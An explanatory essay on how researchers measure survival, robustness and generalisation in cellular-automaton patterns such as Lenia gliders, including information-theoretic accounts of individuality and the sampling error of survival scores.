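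These disagreements can change the main result. Suppose a pattern regains its old form in 40 of 50 obstacle runs, settles into another stable form in five, splits into two neighbouring copies in three and vanishes in two. It scores 0.80 under Cool and colleagues' rule. Under Hamon and colleagues' rule it could score as high as 0.96, high enough to class it as a "sensorimotor agent". A tester can show what lies behind the score by also reporting the number of runs with each outcome.

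Survival can also be measured by duration. When Cool and colleagues ran their patterns through larger environments, they recorded the share of 2,000 steps that each pattern lasted, using its last step inside the neighbourhood as the approximate time of death. A pattern that dies at step 1,950 scores 97.5% on this measure but would fail a pass-or-fail test at step 2,000.

### Deriving the individual from the dynamics

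It would be better if the dynamics themselves showed where the individual is, so that nobody had to choose a mass limit or a typical profile. Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2020), in *The information theory of individuality*, propose that an individual is a collection of parts that carries information from its own past into its future. They divide the world into a system $S$ and an environment $E$ and ask how well the present state of each predicts the next state of the system. Their unit is mutual information, written $I$, the number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. A vertical bar means "when this is already known":

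$$A^* = I(S_{n+1}; S_n), \qquad A = I(S_{n+1}; S_n \mid E_n), \qquad nC = I(S_{n+1}; E_n \mid S_n)$$

Krakauer and colleagues call $A^*$ organismal individuality and $A$ colonial individuality. The third quantity, $nC$, measures how much the environment determines what the system does next. The differences are easiest to see when the system and the environment are each a single cell that is on or off with equal probability, independently of the other.

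| Next state of the system's cell | $A^*$ | $A$ | $nC$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as its own present state | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| Same as the environment's present state | 0 | 0 | 1 bit |
| On if exactly one of the two cells is on | 0 | 1 bit | 1 bit |

In the last row, the system's present state alone gives no information about its future, but together with the environment's state it fully determines that future. For this case, Krakauer and colleagues have in mind loosely bound collections, such as microbial communities, that persist by continually interacting with their surroundings.

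To find an individual, a researcher would try many ways of dividing the world and look for those with high values. *A coarse-graining account of individuality* points out that $n$ cells allow $2^n - 2$ divisions. A 10-by-10 grid already has about $10^{30}$, and the number for the 256-by-256 grid has nearly 20,000 digits. The researcher also has to estimate probabilities for each division from many runs. Twenty cells that are only on or off have about a million joint states, and Lenia's cells are continuous. Krakauer and colleagues' worked example has only two binary units.

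More computing power would not remove every difficulty. Krakauer and colleagues show that $A^*$ and $A$ never fall when the system is enlarged, so the whole grid always scores at least as well as any pattern on it. To get a sharp boundary, a researcher has to choose and add a penalty for size. Movement is also a problem because the candidates in this scheme are fixed sets of variables, as Doubrovinski (2026) notes in *Individuality from information and intervention*, and a glider soon leaves any fixed set of cells.

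Martin Biehl and Daniel Polani get round this by treating an entity as a pattern in space and time, meaning particular values at particular cells and steps, which need not be the same cells throughout. Biehl (2017), in *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, measures how strongly such a pattern $x$ hangs together. For any way of cutting it into parts $x_b$, the measure compares the probability of the whole with what it would be if the parts were independent:

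$$\log_2 \frac{p(x)}{\prod_b p(x_b)}$$

Suppose two cells are always both on or both off, each with probability one half. The probability of "both on" is then 0.5, compared with 0.25 if the cells were independent, so the measure is 1 bit. A pattern is completely integrated if the measure is positive for every possible way of dividing it into parts. Ten cell values can be divided in 115,975 ways and twenty in about 52 trillion. A Lenia pattern has hundreds of cell values at each step. Biehl calculated the measure for small Markov chains, which are systems whose next state depends only on the present one, possibly with some randomness.

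Doubrovinski's own method tracks individuals by intervention. Two regions can belong to one lineage if changing the earlier region changes the later one, and the change can be inferred from the later region's contents. Two identical copies are separate individuals when changes to one don't affect the other. When an individual divides, its lineage branches, and there is no further fact about which copy is the original. Doubrovinski proves that, in a simple automaton called the parity rule, a square region $q$ cells wide splits into four separate individuals by step $q$.

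This method handles division far better than a pass-or-fail rule, but it works poorly for robust patterns. A pattern that recovers completely keeps almost no trace of the change it went through, apart perhaps from a new heading, so the change can't be detected from its later state. The method also relies on Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given piece of data, and no general procedure can compute that. Hamon and colleagues cite the earlier information measures as a possible direction for future work but describe them as difficult to implement.

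### Who draws the line

Enactivists have an objection that better mathematics might not answer. In a 2009 paper on the definition of agency, Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde required that an agent define its own individuality, as a living cell does by building its membrane. In the Lenia tests, however, researchers decide what counts as the pattern and when it has gone. If Hamon and colleagues had allowed the average mass to change by a factor of only 1.5 instead of two, some survivors might have been counted as failures, even though nothing on the grid would have been different.

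This objection also applies to the information measures. Krakauer and colleagues need a penalty for size, and Biehl and Polani (2017), in *Action and perception for spatiotemporal patterns*, describe the set of patterns that count as entities as a "largely independent choice". One option they mention is the closed network of processes that Beer found in the glider. That network is a fact about the Game of Life, but the observer still decides whether to treat closure as the mark of an individual.

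Perhaps no measurement could avoid such a decision. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that anyone who measures a system's agency must first choose its boundary, and that nearly every agent has several plausible ones. In an example they borrow from Niels Bohr, a stick in a person's hand may belong with the person or with the surroundings, depending on the activity. A learning program's boundary can include its whole neural network and random number generator, or only the network's last few layers, and quantities such as the best available policy change with the choice. Abel and colleagues argue the same of the other conditions in the 2009 definition, including the requirement that the agent have its own goals or norms.

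*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that this makes agency "a property of perspective rather than of the system itself". The objection is fair if the choice of boundary is arbitrary. Abel and colleagues say that the commitments behind a judgement of agency are arbitrary, but their examples show only that more than one boundary can be reasonable. Some boundaries are still worse than others, such as one drawn through the middle of the stick.

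An observer's criterion for survival can detect a boundary that the system itself maintains. Doctors can define death by the loss of heartbeat or by the loss of brain activity, and the choice may change the time on the death certificate, but it doesn't follow that the doctors were keeping the patient alive. Likewise, the fact that researchers wrote the survival rule is no evidence that a Lenia pattern lacks a boundary of its own. The need for a criterion is also no evidence that the pattern has such a boundary, because Abel and colleagues' argument applies just as well to a rock.

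Varying the criterion gives some indication of whether it marks a real division between outcomes. If the mass limits and $d_{\max}$ can change considerably without altering the verdicts, the outcomes probably fall into separate groups, and any threshold in the gap between them will do. There is likely to be such a gap between a recovered pattern and an empty grid. When a pattern has changed form, there may be no gap between "altered" and "replaced", and the verdict would then depend mostly on the experimenter's choice of threshold.

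## Measuring robustness to perturbations

Once a tester has a survival criterion, they can score a system by disturbing it many times and recording how often it survives. The score depends on which disturbances the tester picks, so the clearest place to start is a system small enough that someone could try every disturbance.

### Every perturbation of a glider

Testing a system against every perturbation would give its cognitive domain, the set of perturbations it survives. Maturana and Varela called this domain "cognitive" because they held that a system can know its surroundings only by changing in response to them and continuing to exist. Beer (2014) remarks in *The Cognitive Domain of a Glider in the Game of Life* that "domain of interactions" would be a more neutral name.

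A score needs a number, and the obvious candidate is the share of all possible perturbations that the system survives:

$$\text{share survived} = \frac{\text{number of perturbations survived}}{\text{number of possible perturbations}}$$

Hamon and colleagues credit this version to Beer (2019), in *Bittorio revisited*, and treat it as the ideal, with their own score as a proxy. The share of perturbations a system survives is less informative than the set it survives, because two systems can survive the same share without surviving any of the same perturbations.

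In the 2014 article, Beer tested a glider against every possible state of the cells around it. The glider takes up 22 cells and is surrounded by 24 more, each of which can be live or dead, so there are $2^{24}$, or 16,777,216, possible surroundings. Beer imposed every one of them on each of the glider's two shapes, the wedge and the rocket, with the rest of the grid empty, and checked whether a glider was still there one step later. The wedge survived 72,440 of the surroundings (0.43%) and the rocket survived 22,496 (0.13%). These counts include 1,148 surroundings that both shapes survived. Neither shape survived 16,683,428 of the surroundings.

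The cases in which the glider survives fall into six classes according to what it does next. Handedness here means which of its two mirror-image forms the glider has.

| Shape | Response | Number of perturbations |
|---|---|---|
| Wedge | Carries on as if the surroundings were empty | 8,320 |
| Wedge | Keeps its direction but stays a wedge for another step | 21,112 |
| Wedge | Reverses direction and keeps its handedness | 34,816 |
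| Wedge | Reverses direction and changes its handedness | 8,192 |
| Rocket | Carries on as if the surroundings were empty | 15,456 |
| Rocket | Turns through a right angle but stays a rocket for another step | 7,040 |

In a quarter of these cases of survival, the surroundings did not affect the glider. A survival score counts these cases the same as those in which the glider turned round.

The size of each class follows from the rule of the Game of Life. For example, 8,192 perturbations make the wedge reverse direction and change its handedness. One of the wedge's dead cells has three live neighbours within the glider and would normally come alive, but this response requires it to stay dead. A particular cell outside the glider must therefore be live to bring the count to four. By similar reasoning, six other outside cells must be dead, and another six can take only four patterns between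 them. The remaining 11 cells can have any value, so the total is $4 \times 2^{11} = 8{,}192$.

The glider looks very fragile, with a survival rate below half a per cent, when every arrangement of the 24 surrounding cells is given equal weight. A typical arrangement has about 12 live cells. But a Game of Life grid that has been running for a while is mostly empty, so a glider crossing it usually has no live cells around it. The full count includes that common situation as only one case among 16.8 million. The result of testing all possible perturbations therefore still depends on how much weight each one is given.

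The measurement also requires choosing how far from the glider to vary the cells. When Beer and colleagues let the next ring of 32 cells vary as well, the glider survived one step in about 0.13% of configurations, compared with an average of 0.28% for the two shapes when that ring was empty. The second ring matters because it affects the next state of the cells the glider is about to move into.

Many patterns in the Game of Life seem to be fragile. In *Resilient Life*, Cika, Cohen and colleagues (2020) subjected many of them to various perturbations, measured recovery in several ways and found that resilience was rare.

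### From a full count to a sample

Lenia has too many possible perturbations to enumerate. In Hamon and colleagues' basic test alone, the 23 randomly placed disks have about $10^{88}$ possible arrangements if a disk can be centred on any cell. Cell values are also continuous, so "the share of all perturbations" has no definite value until someone decides how to weight the perturbations.

The tester therefore chooses a probability distribution $D$ over perturbations. Let $S(p)$ be 1 if the system meets the survival criterion after perturbation $p$, and 0 if it does not. The robustness score is the average of $S$ over the distribution, and the tester estimates it from $N$ randomly drawn perturbations:

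$$R = \int S(p)\, D(p)\, dp, \qquad \hat R = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} S(p_i)$$

Other fields use measures of the same form. The systems biologist Hiroaki Kitano proposed a general measure of robustness that averages a system's performance over perturbations, weighted by their probability. *Conditional robustness analysis for fragility discovery and target identification in biochemical networks* starts from this measure. Physicists use a closely related measure called "basin stability", the probability that a system returns to its attractor after a random perturbation, and have applied it to power grids, among other things.

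Schultz, Menck and colleagues (2016), in *Potentials and Limits to Basin Stability Estimation*, give the standard error of such an estimate:

$$\text{standard error} = \sqrt{\frac{R(1-R)}{N}}$$

This formula doesn't include the size of the system, so fifty runs give as precise a score for a pattern on a huge grid as for one on a tiny grid, although each run may take longer on the larger grid. Halving the error takes four times as many runs.

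Sampling works badly when survival is rare. If a tester drew 50 of Beer's perturbations at random and applied them to the wedge, there would be an 80% chance that no glider survived. In that case the score would be 0, even though the wedge can survive 72,440 of the perturbations. The tester would need about 230 draws to expect one survivor.

Rounding errors can also change the outcome of a run that passes close to the edge of a basin. Schultz and colleagues studied a driven pendulum with tangled basins and found that changing the numerical precision altered the outcome of some individual runs but hardly changed the overall fraction of runs reaching each outcome. In a second system, where every point of one basin had points of another arbitrarily close to it, these fractions shifted by up to 50%. They suggest repeating the estimate at a lower precision and checking that the result changes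 by less than the sampling error. This is a sensible precaution for Lenia, where the survival of some gliders depends on how finely the computer divides space and time.

### A separate channel for obstacles

Hamon and colleagues wanted perturbations that they could place exactly and that would stay put. Ordinary Lenia matter grows, decays and moves, so they used a version of Lenia with two overlaid grids, called channels. The pattern forms in one channel and disk-shaped obstacles sit in the other. No rule updates the obstacle channel, so a pattern can't push an obstacle away or wear it down.

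A hand-made rule links the disks to the pattern. For each cell, it takes a weighted average $x$ of the obstacle values within a radius of four cells, and applies the growth function

$$G(x) = -10 \cdot \text{clip}(x - 10^{-8},\, 0,\, 1),$$

where "clip" keeps the value between 0 and 1. In the middle of a disk, $x$ is 1 and growth is −10. The model divides growth by a number between 1 and 10 before adding it to the cell, so the disk subtracts at least 1, which is the most a cell can hold. Any matter there vanishes in one step unless the pattern's own rules push strongly the other way. Away from the disks, $x$ is 0 and the rule does nothing.

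No other rule reads the obstacle channel, so a pattern senses obstacles only on contact, which Hamon and colleagues compare to touch rather than sight or smell. This limits what the score can measure, because a pattern cannot steer around a disk it has not yet hit. Except by luck, it survives only by taking damage, rebuilding itself and getting away.

### Searching with goals that move further away

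Most Lenia rules produce nothing worth testing, because the matter usually fades away or spreads across the grid. To find better ones, Hamon and colleagues used an intrinsically motivated goal exploration process, a search technique that researchers first developed as a model of curiosity in children. Each goal is a position on the grid, and the search repeats four steps:

1. Choose a goal, usually a little beyond the positions that earlier patterns have reached.
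2. Look through the records for the parameter set whose pattern came closest to that goal, leaving out sets whose patterns tended to collapse or explode.
3. Adjust those parameters by gradient descent.
4. Run the result with 20 random arrangements of obstacles and record the average position that the pattern reaches.

To perform gradient descent, the program simulates 50 steps and measures the squared difference between the final grid and a small disk of matter drawn at the goal. It then works backwards through the 50 steps to calculate how a slight change in each parameter would alter this error, and shifts the parameters in the direction that reduces it. The same procedure adjusts the starting pattern, a square of 40 by 40 cells.

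The method needs some overlap between the pattern and the target disk. If the two are far apart, moving the pattern slightly closer doesn't change the error, so the calculation gives no direction to follow. The goals therefore move away gradually. The first eight advance across the grid in steps of about 15 cells, and later ones are partly random. During the search, the left half of the grid is clear and the right half contains eight randomly placed disks. The search therefore produces patterns that can cross open ground first, and later goals require them to get past obstacles.

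Hamon and colleagues also ran the search with parts of the method removed. Without obstacles, the search found patterns that moved faster on an open grid but were much less robust, even compared with equally fast patterns from the full method. When they replaced gradient descent with random mutation, most patterns exploded or vanished. Much of the robustness that the test later detects therefore comes from the experimenters' objective, which was for a pattern to reach a given place intact.

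### The basic obstacle test

For each moving pattern, the basic test consists of 50 runs of 2,000 steps with 24 disk-shaped obstacles of radius 10. The program places 23 disks at random over the whole grid and puts the last one where the undisturbed pattern would be at step 1,000, to make sure that the pattern hits something. It also clears obstacles from the starting area and a 10-cell margin around it, so that the pattern has room to form.

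Hamon and colleagues repeated the search ten times. Each repetition produced 160 parameter sets, of which 40 were random starting points and 120 came from the loop. For comparison, they also did a purely random search with the same number of simulation runs.

| | Goal-directed search | Random search |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation runs used in the search | About 117,000 | 117,000 |
| Parameter sets produced | 1,600 | 117,000 |
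| Moving patterns | 486 | 30 |
| Moving patterns that scored above 0.95 | 261 | 20 |

The success rates per parameter set, 30% for the goal-directed search and 0.03% for the random search, exaggerate the difference between them. The goal-directed search used many simulation runs to produce each of its 1,600 sets, whereas the random search used one run per set. For the same number of runs, the goal-directed search still found 16 times as many moving patterns and 13 times as many that scored above 0.95.

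Among patterns that can move, those found by goal-directed search did not pass the basic test more often than those found by random search. Of the moving patterns from goal-directed search, 54% scored above 0.95, compared with 67% of those from random search. The random group had only 30 patterns, so its true rate could be anywhere from about 49% to 81%, and the difference could be due to chance. The clearer benefits of goal-directed search are that it finds more moving patterns and that they move faster among obstacles.

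The successes were concentrated in a few repetitions. According to the appendix to Hamon and colleagues' preprint, two of the ten repetitions produced 183 of the 261 patterns that scored above 0.95, and the median was five per repetition. Each repetition builds new parameter sets out of earlier ones, so many of the 261 patterns are probably closely related. The number of successful repetitions is therefore a better measure of the method's reliability than the number of patterns, and nine of the ten repetitions found at least one.

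### The sampling error of a score

A score from 50 runs is less exact than it looks. Suppose a pattern survives 48 of them, the smallest number that clears the 0.95 threshold. The Wilson interval, a standard way to express the uncertainty of a proportion, is

$$\frac{\hat R + \dfrac{z^2}{2N} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat R(1-\hat R)}{N} + \dfrac{z^2}{4N^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{N}}$$

with $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence. For $\hat R = 0.96$ and $N = 50$, it runs from about 0.87 to 0.99. This calculation, like the ones that follow, is not Hamon and colleagues' own. A pattern that just qualifies as a "sensorimotor agent" might really die in one run out of eight, or in one out of a hundred.

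A threshold of at least 48 survivals in 50 runs misclassifies some patterns by chance. A pattern with a true survival rate of 0.90 passes 11% of the time, one with a rate of 0.95 passes 54% of the time, and one with a rate of 0.98 fails about 8% of the time.

Chance matters more when a tester screens hundreds of patterns and keeps the best, because the selected group will include some that were lucky. Retesting the selected patterns with new obstacles and more runs would correct for this. If a pattern survived 480 of 500 runs, the interval for its survival rate would shrink to between 0.94 and 0.97.

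If the system survives all 50 runs, the simple formula for the standard error gives zero, even though some uncertainty remains. *Deciphering the imprint of topology on nonlinear dynamical network stability* (2016) uses an adjusted estimate to avoid this problem. The Wilson interval also avoids it, and runs from 0.93 to 1 for 50 survivals out of 50.

These intervals describe how far the score might change if the tester drew another 50 arrangements from the same distribution, so they do not apply to other kinds of obstacle.

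### When the obstacles are too easy

A test is too easy if patterns that differ in sturdiness all score close to 1. Hamon and colleagues compared ten patterns each from the goal-directed search, the random search and the original Lenia papers, whose patterns were mostly found by hand. From each source they took the fastest patterns that had scored above 0.95 in the basic test. The table gives the average share of runs that the patterns survived with different obstacles. The search included no moving obstacles.

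| Obstacles | Goal-directed search | Random search | Original Lenia papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 still disks | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 48 still disks | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| 24 disks moving 1 cell every 3 steps | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| 24 disks moving 1 cell per step | 0.97 | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| 24 disks moving 3 cells per step | 0.32 | 0.07 | 0.00 |

The scores with 24 still disks were bound to be high, because the researchers had selected the patterns for passing almost the same test. Doubling the number of disks to 48 hardly changed any of the scores, so adding still disks of this size does little to make the test harder. Moving disks make it much harder and reveal large differences between groups that had looked identical.

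Obstacle size also affects the result. When Hamon and colleagues replaced the 24 disks with about 150 disks of radius 4, which cover roughly the same total area, the average for the goal-directed patterns fell from 0.99 to 0.90. Reporting only that obstacles covered a tenth of the grid would therefore be incomplete.

A robustness test is more informative if researchers strengthen the perturbation until most patterns fail and report survival at each strength. Toxicologists similarly look for the dose that kills half the animals in a trial. If we interpolate between the speeds that Hamon and colleagues tested, survival falls to one half at about 2.5 cells per step for the goal-directed patterns, 0.8 for the random ones and 0.5 for those from the original papers. These speeds distinguish the groups far better than three scores of 0.99.

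Patterns with the same score can also have hit very different numbers of obstacles. Among obstacles, the goal-directed patterns averaged 1.94 cells per step and those from the original papers 0.34. Over 2,000 steps, that is roughly 3,900 cells compared with 700, so the faster patterns probably hit far more disks. A pattern that stops for good after its first collision faces almost no further danger from still disks. Moving disks reduce this advantage because they can hit a pattern that stays still. For still disks, a tester could count the collisions in each run and report deaths per collision alongside the score. A run with no collisions doesn't test robustness to obstacles, and a test with many such runs is too easy, whatever the scores.

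A test can also be too hard to be informative. When obstacles moved at 3 cells per step, every pattern from the original papers died in every run. A tester who used only those obstacles could not tell that these patterns cope well with still disks.

### How the length of the run changes the score

Measured robustness can depend heavily on how long the observer watches, as Beer's glider shows. Of the 72,440 perturbations that the wedge survived for one step, it survived only 4,458 for a second step. The live cells around the glider also follow the rule of the Game of Life, and the cells they produce can hit it again. After five steps 2,362 cases were left, and 2,241 lasted beyond ten. The survival rate fell from 0.43% after one step to 0.013% after ten, with nearly all of the drop at the second step.

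Longer runs can raise a score when the criterion is recovery. *Bounding the first exit from the basin* (2017) defines a version of basin stability that counts only the systems that return to their attractor within a time limit. A longer limit gives slower systems time to return, so the score rises with the limit and then levels off. If a tester requires a pattern both to survive and to regain its form, a short run counts some slow recoveries as failures and some patterns that would later die as survivors, so a longer run can raise or lower the score.

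In the basic obstacle test, the disks stay on the grid throughout, so a pattern can keep colliding with them. If its risk of dying stayed constant, a score of 0.96 over 2,000 steps would fall to 0.92 over 4,000 steps and 0.82 over 10,000. But the risk may change. Because the disks are fixed and the rule contains no randomness, a pattern might settle into a route that it repeats forever without further harm.

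The step at which each pattern dies helps distinguish these possibilities. If deaths stop early in the run, a longer test would probably give a similar score. If they continue at a steady rate up to step 2,000, the score depends on the run length and is hard to interpret without it.

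## Testing generalisation to new conditions

A pattern might pass the basic obstacle test only because the search fitted it to still disks with a radius of 10 cells. Hamon and colleagues therefore ran a further 45 tests, mostly under conditions absent from the search. They infer a "degree of agency" from generalisation, based mostly on the results of these tests.

### Nine families at five strengths

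Nine families of tests each vary one setting over five values. Each pattern gets ten runs of 2,000 steps at every value, and the scoring is the same as in the basic test.

| Family | Values tested | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Number of obstacles | 24, 30, 36, 42, 48 | Surroundings |
| Radius of obstacles, in cells | 4, 7, 10, 13, 16 | Surroundings |
| Speed of obstacles, in cells per step | 1/3, 1/2, 1, 2, 3 | Surroundings |
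| Average updates per cell per step | 0.2, 0.6, 1.0, 1.4, 1.8 | Rule |
| Share of cells with noisy updates | 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1.0 | Rule |
| Size of the update noise | 0.2, 0.6, 1.0, 1.4, 1.8 | Rule |
| Share of starting cells with noise | 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1.0 | Starting pattern |
| Size of the starting noise | 0.5, 1.5, 2.5, 3.5, 4.5 | Starting pattern |
| Scale | 0.15, 0.65, 1.15, 1.65, 2.15 | Rule and starting pattern |

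The program moves the obstacles by shifting the whole obstacle grid to the left, so all the disks travel together. At an update rate of 0.2, each cell has a 20% chance of updating at each step. At 1.8, every cell updates once and then has an 80% chance of updating again. Hamon and colleagues took the idea of random updating from research on neural cellular automata, in which a small neural network serves as the rule. An ordinary cellular automaton needs a global clock to update all its cells at once, which natural systems lack.

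For the noise tests, the program adds random numbers from a normal distribution, either to each cell's growth or to the starting pattern. The size of the noise is the standard deviation of these numbers. For the scale tests, the program multiplies the radius of the kernels by the given factor and resizes the starting square to match.

The 45 tests contain only 41 different new conditions. Three repeat the basic test, because two families include 24 disks of radius 10 and an update rate of 1.0 is the ordinary rule. Another is a duplicate, because noise of size 1 in every cell appears in two families. The preprint's text gives the sizes of the update noise as 0.5 to 4.5, but its results table gives them as 0.2 to 1.8. The table is probably right, because its rows for noise of size 1 in every cell are identical, as they should be if they describe the same test.

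### Results by family

In the preprint, Hamon and colleagues report average scores for four groups, and the *Science Advances* article describes the same four. Three are the groups of ten fast, sturdy patterns compared earlier, one each from the goal-directed search, the random search and the original Lenia papers. The fourth contains all 91 patterns that moved more than one cell per step on average among obstacles, all from the goal-directed search. The table shows some of the results and labels the patterns from the original papers "hand-found".

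| Test | Goal-directed, ten fastest | Goal-directed, all 91 fast patterns | Random search | Hand-found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle radius 4 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| Obstacle speed 1 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| Obstacle speed 2 | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.13 | 0.00 |
| Update rate 0.2 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Update noise of size 1, 40% of cells | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| Update noise of size 1, all cells | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.70 |
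| Update noise of size 1.4, all cells | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.56 |
| Starting noise of size 1, all cells | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| Starting noise of size 4.5, all cells | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.32 |
| Scale 0.15 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| Scale 0.65 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Scale 2.15 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 1.00 |

Survival among moving obstacles depends strongly on how fast the pattern itself moves. The ten fastest goal-directed patterns, which average nearly 2 cells per step, almost always survive disks that move at 1 cell per step, but their score drops to 0.71 when the disks move at 2. The much slower hand-found patterns already fail at 1. A pattern faster than the disks can escape after a collision, while a slower one may be overrun before it regrows. This family of tests therefore partly measures speed, and the researchers also used speed to choose the ten patterns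 in each group.

Changing the update rate does almost no harm. The only score below 0.99 is 0.89, for random-search patterns at a rate of 0.6. The test at 0.2 is easier than it looks, because each cell updates only about 480 times in 2,000 steps, including the last 100 steps at the normal rate. A fair comparison with the ordinary rule would need a run about four times as long.

When noise of size 4.5 is added to the starting square, 94% of runs with the goal-directed patterns still end with a compact, stable pattern. Cell values run only from 0 to 1, so this noise wipes out nearly all the information in the square. If the program clips the result to the usual range, a cell that was 0 has a 41% chance of becoming 1, and a cell that was 1 has a 50% chance of staying at 1. Hamon and colleagues conclude that the final form is a strong attractor, meaning that many starting patterns lead to it.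 This doesn't follow from the score alone, because a different stable form would also count as survival.

Most patterns also tolerate a change of scale, but at a scale of 0.15 no hand-found pattern survives, while nine of the ten goal-directed ones do. The same factor may affect some patterns more than others. It would shrink the radius of Orbium's neighbourhood from 13 cells to about two, leaving little room for a ring-shaped kernel. Kernels in the automated searches had a maximum radius of between 15 and 40 cells, so the largest would still reach six cells.

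### Why the order reverses

With obstacles that move at 1 cell per step, goal-directed patterns score 0.97 and hand-found ones 0.02. With update noise of size 1 in every cell, goal-directed patterns score 0.32 and hand-found ones 0.70. Neither group generalises better in both conditions, so any overall ranking would depend on how much weight each family of conditions gets.

One possible reason for the reversal is how the program adds noise. It adds the noise to a cell's growth, then divides the total by a number between 1 and 10 that differs between patterns. Noise of size 1 therefore shifts a cell by about 1 in a pattern that divides by 1, but only by about 0.1 in one that divides by 10, as Orbium does. Dividing by a smaller number also lets a pattern change more in each step, which probably helps it move fast. If so, selecting the fastest patterns also selected the ones that received the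 most noise. Consistent with this, the ten fastest goal-directed patterns did worse under full noise than the wider group of 91.

The reversal may also reflect a real trade-off. Noise also affects empty space, where growth under Orbium's rule is −1. Noise of size 1 outweighs this in about 16% of cells at every step, so specks of matter keep appearing all over the grid. A rule that quickly rebuilds a damaged pattern might also build on these specks. A tester could distinguish the two explanations by repeating the test with noise that has the same size after the division. If the hand-found patterns still did better, the program's scaling of the noise could not fully explain the reversal.

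The comparison also rests on few patterns. When scores between 0 and 1 average 0.70, the largest possible standard deviation is

$$\sqrt{0.7 \times 0.3} \approx 0.46,$$

and they reach it only if seven out of ten patterns score 1 and the other three score 0. Hamon and colleagues report exactly this value for the hand-found patterns under full noise. Seven of them therefore survived every run, and three survived none. If two of the seven had been as fragile as those three, the average would have been 0.50. The gap between the groups is wider at a noise size of 1.4, where the scores are 0.56 and 0.03, so the reversal is unlikely to be pure chance.

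### How much ten runs can show

A perfect score of ten survivals in ten runs is weak evidence about a single pattern, because the Wilson interval extends down to a true survival rate of about 0.72. A pattern with a true survival rate of 95% in every test would still die at least once in about 18 of 45 tests with ten runs each, so small differences between one pattern's scores mean little. A group average of 1.00 is stronger evidence because it represents 100 survivals in 100 runs, but it describes only those ten patterns.

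In the scale tests, ten runs are probably no better than one. The standard deviations have their largest possible values throughout, so each pattern survived either all ten runs or none. We would expect this if the scale tests involve no randomness, because Lenia's rule always produces the same result from the same start. More runs would add nothing unless the tester varied something between them, such as the starting pattern or the exact scale.

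### Tests judged by eye

Hamon and colleagues also tried conditions that they did not score. They drew walls, corners, mazes and dead ends on the grid, and sent small, fast obstacles at the patterns. They report that patterns got through many of these layouts, but that some well-placed obstacles killed them or made them explode. The experiment in which they erased part of a pattern was also unscored. They also replaced the starting square with simple shapes. A disk of about the same size, brighter on one side, developed into the familiar form, and a very large disk broke up into several patterns. Smaller or perfectly symmetrical disks often died out.

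To test how patterns interact, Hamon and colleagues placed several copies of a starting square on a grid of 512 by 256 cells. Colliding Orbiums tend to die or explode, but several of the goal-directed patterns stayed separate when they met. Hamon and colleagues suggest that the search caused this by penalising patterns that grew too large, which may have favoured rules that also stop growth near another pattern, but they have not tested this. Some pairs that travelled together separated briefly at an obstacle and then rejoined. Collisions seemed to produce a third pattern when one of the two patterns had just hit a wall and was regrowing.

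In another experiment, a pattern followed a disk of new material that the experimenter moved around. The researchers had to add a rule for this material, so they generated candidates at random, hand-picked those that attracted one particular pattern, and then tested them on other patterns. The added rule made some of those patterns unstable, and the reported results come from the ones that stayed stable. The experiment shows that someone can steer certain patterns, but it provides little evidence about generalisation because the researchers selected the rule for the response they wanted.

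All these observations, and some statements about the scored tests, rest on films and descriptions, without a count of successes and failures. The scores show that a compact pattern survived at a smaller scale or a lower update rate, but Hamon and colleagues judged by eye that it kept its shape and behaviour. Measuring shape and the outcomes of meetings would not be difficult. A tester could launch two copies of a pattern at each other from 100 random angles and record how often they separate, merge, multiply or die. The tester could also compare shapes with Cool and colleagues' measure of resemblance instead of judging them by eye, at least where the scale stays the same.

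### New to the search or new to the pattern

Moving disks and noisy updates were new to the goal-directed search, which included only still disks and regular updates. The pattern in a test run, however, develops from the same starting square under the same rule every time and carries nothing over from earlier runs, so its first still disk is as new to it as its first moving one.

The search adapted to its conditions, and there is good evidence that the result carried over to others. Patterns from the version of the search without obstacles were worse at surviving both still and moving obstacles than patterns from the version with still obstacles. Neither version included moving obstacles, so searching with still ones must have helped. Similarly, a newly hatched turtle can cope with a beach unlike any its ancestors used because selection has shaped its lineage, although the hatchling itself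 has learned nothing about beaches. In the search, the lineage is the chain of parameter sets, each adjusted from an earlier one.

Conditions that are new to one group may be familiar to another. The random search did not include obstacles, so even the basic obstacle test was a generalisation test for its patterns, and two-thirds of the moving ones did well. Noise in the starting square is hardly new to these patterns, because each grew from a square of random values. Comparing groups on "unseen conditions" therefore requires a list of what each search included.

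A tester could also check whether a pattern benefits from experience within a run. If it does, it should survive its fifth collision more often than its first, after allowing for any remaining damage. There is little reason to expect this from a pattern that recovers completely, since only its position and heading would differ from before the collision. Without such an improvement, "generalisation" describes how widely the solution found by the search works and does not imply that the pattern has learned.

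### Changing the surroundings or the physics

A moving disk disturbs an existing pattern without changing its rule, whereas changing the update rate or the scale alters the rule by which the pattern's cells produce one another. For an animal, altering the rule would be like changing the strength of chemical bonds rather than the weather.

If the rule is part of what defines the system, a pattern at a scale of 0.65 is a different system. Its survival shows that a similar pattern can exist under a similar rule, and suggests that the pattern doesn't depend on one exact resolution, unlike some of Davis's gliders. But no pattern goes through a change in the scale test, because the program sets the new scale before the run begins and a smaller or larger pattern forms at that scale. The changes to updates also begin at the start of the run, so a failure may mean that the pattern never formed. To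 find out whether an existing pattern can withstand a change, a tester would need to let it form first and then introduce the change at, say, step 500.

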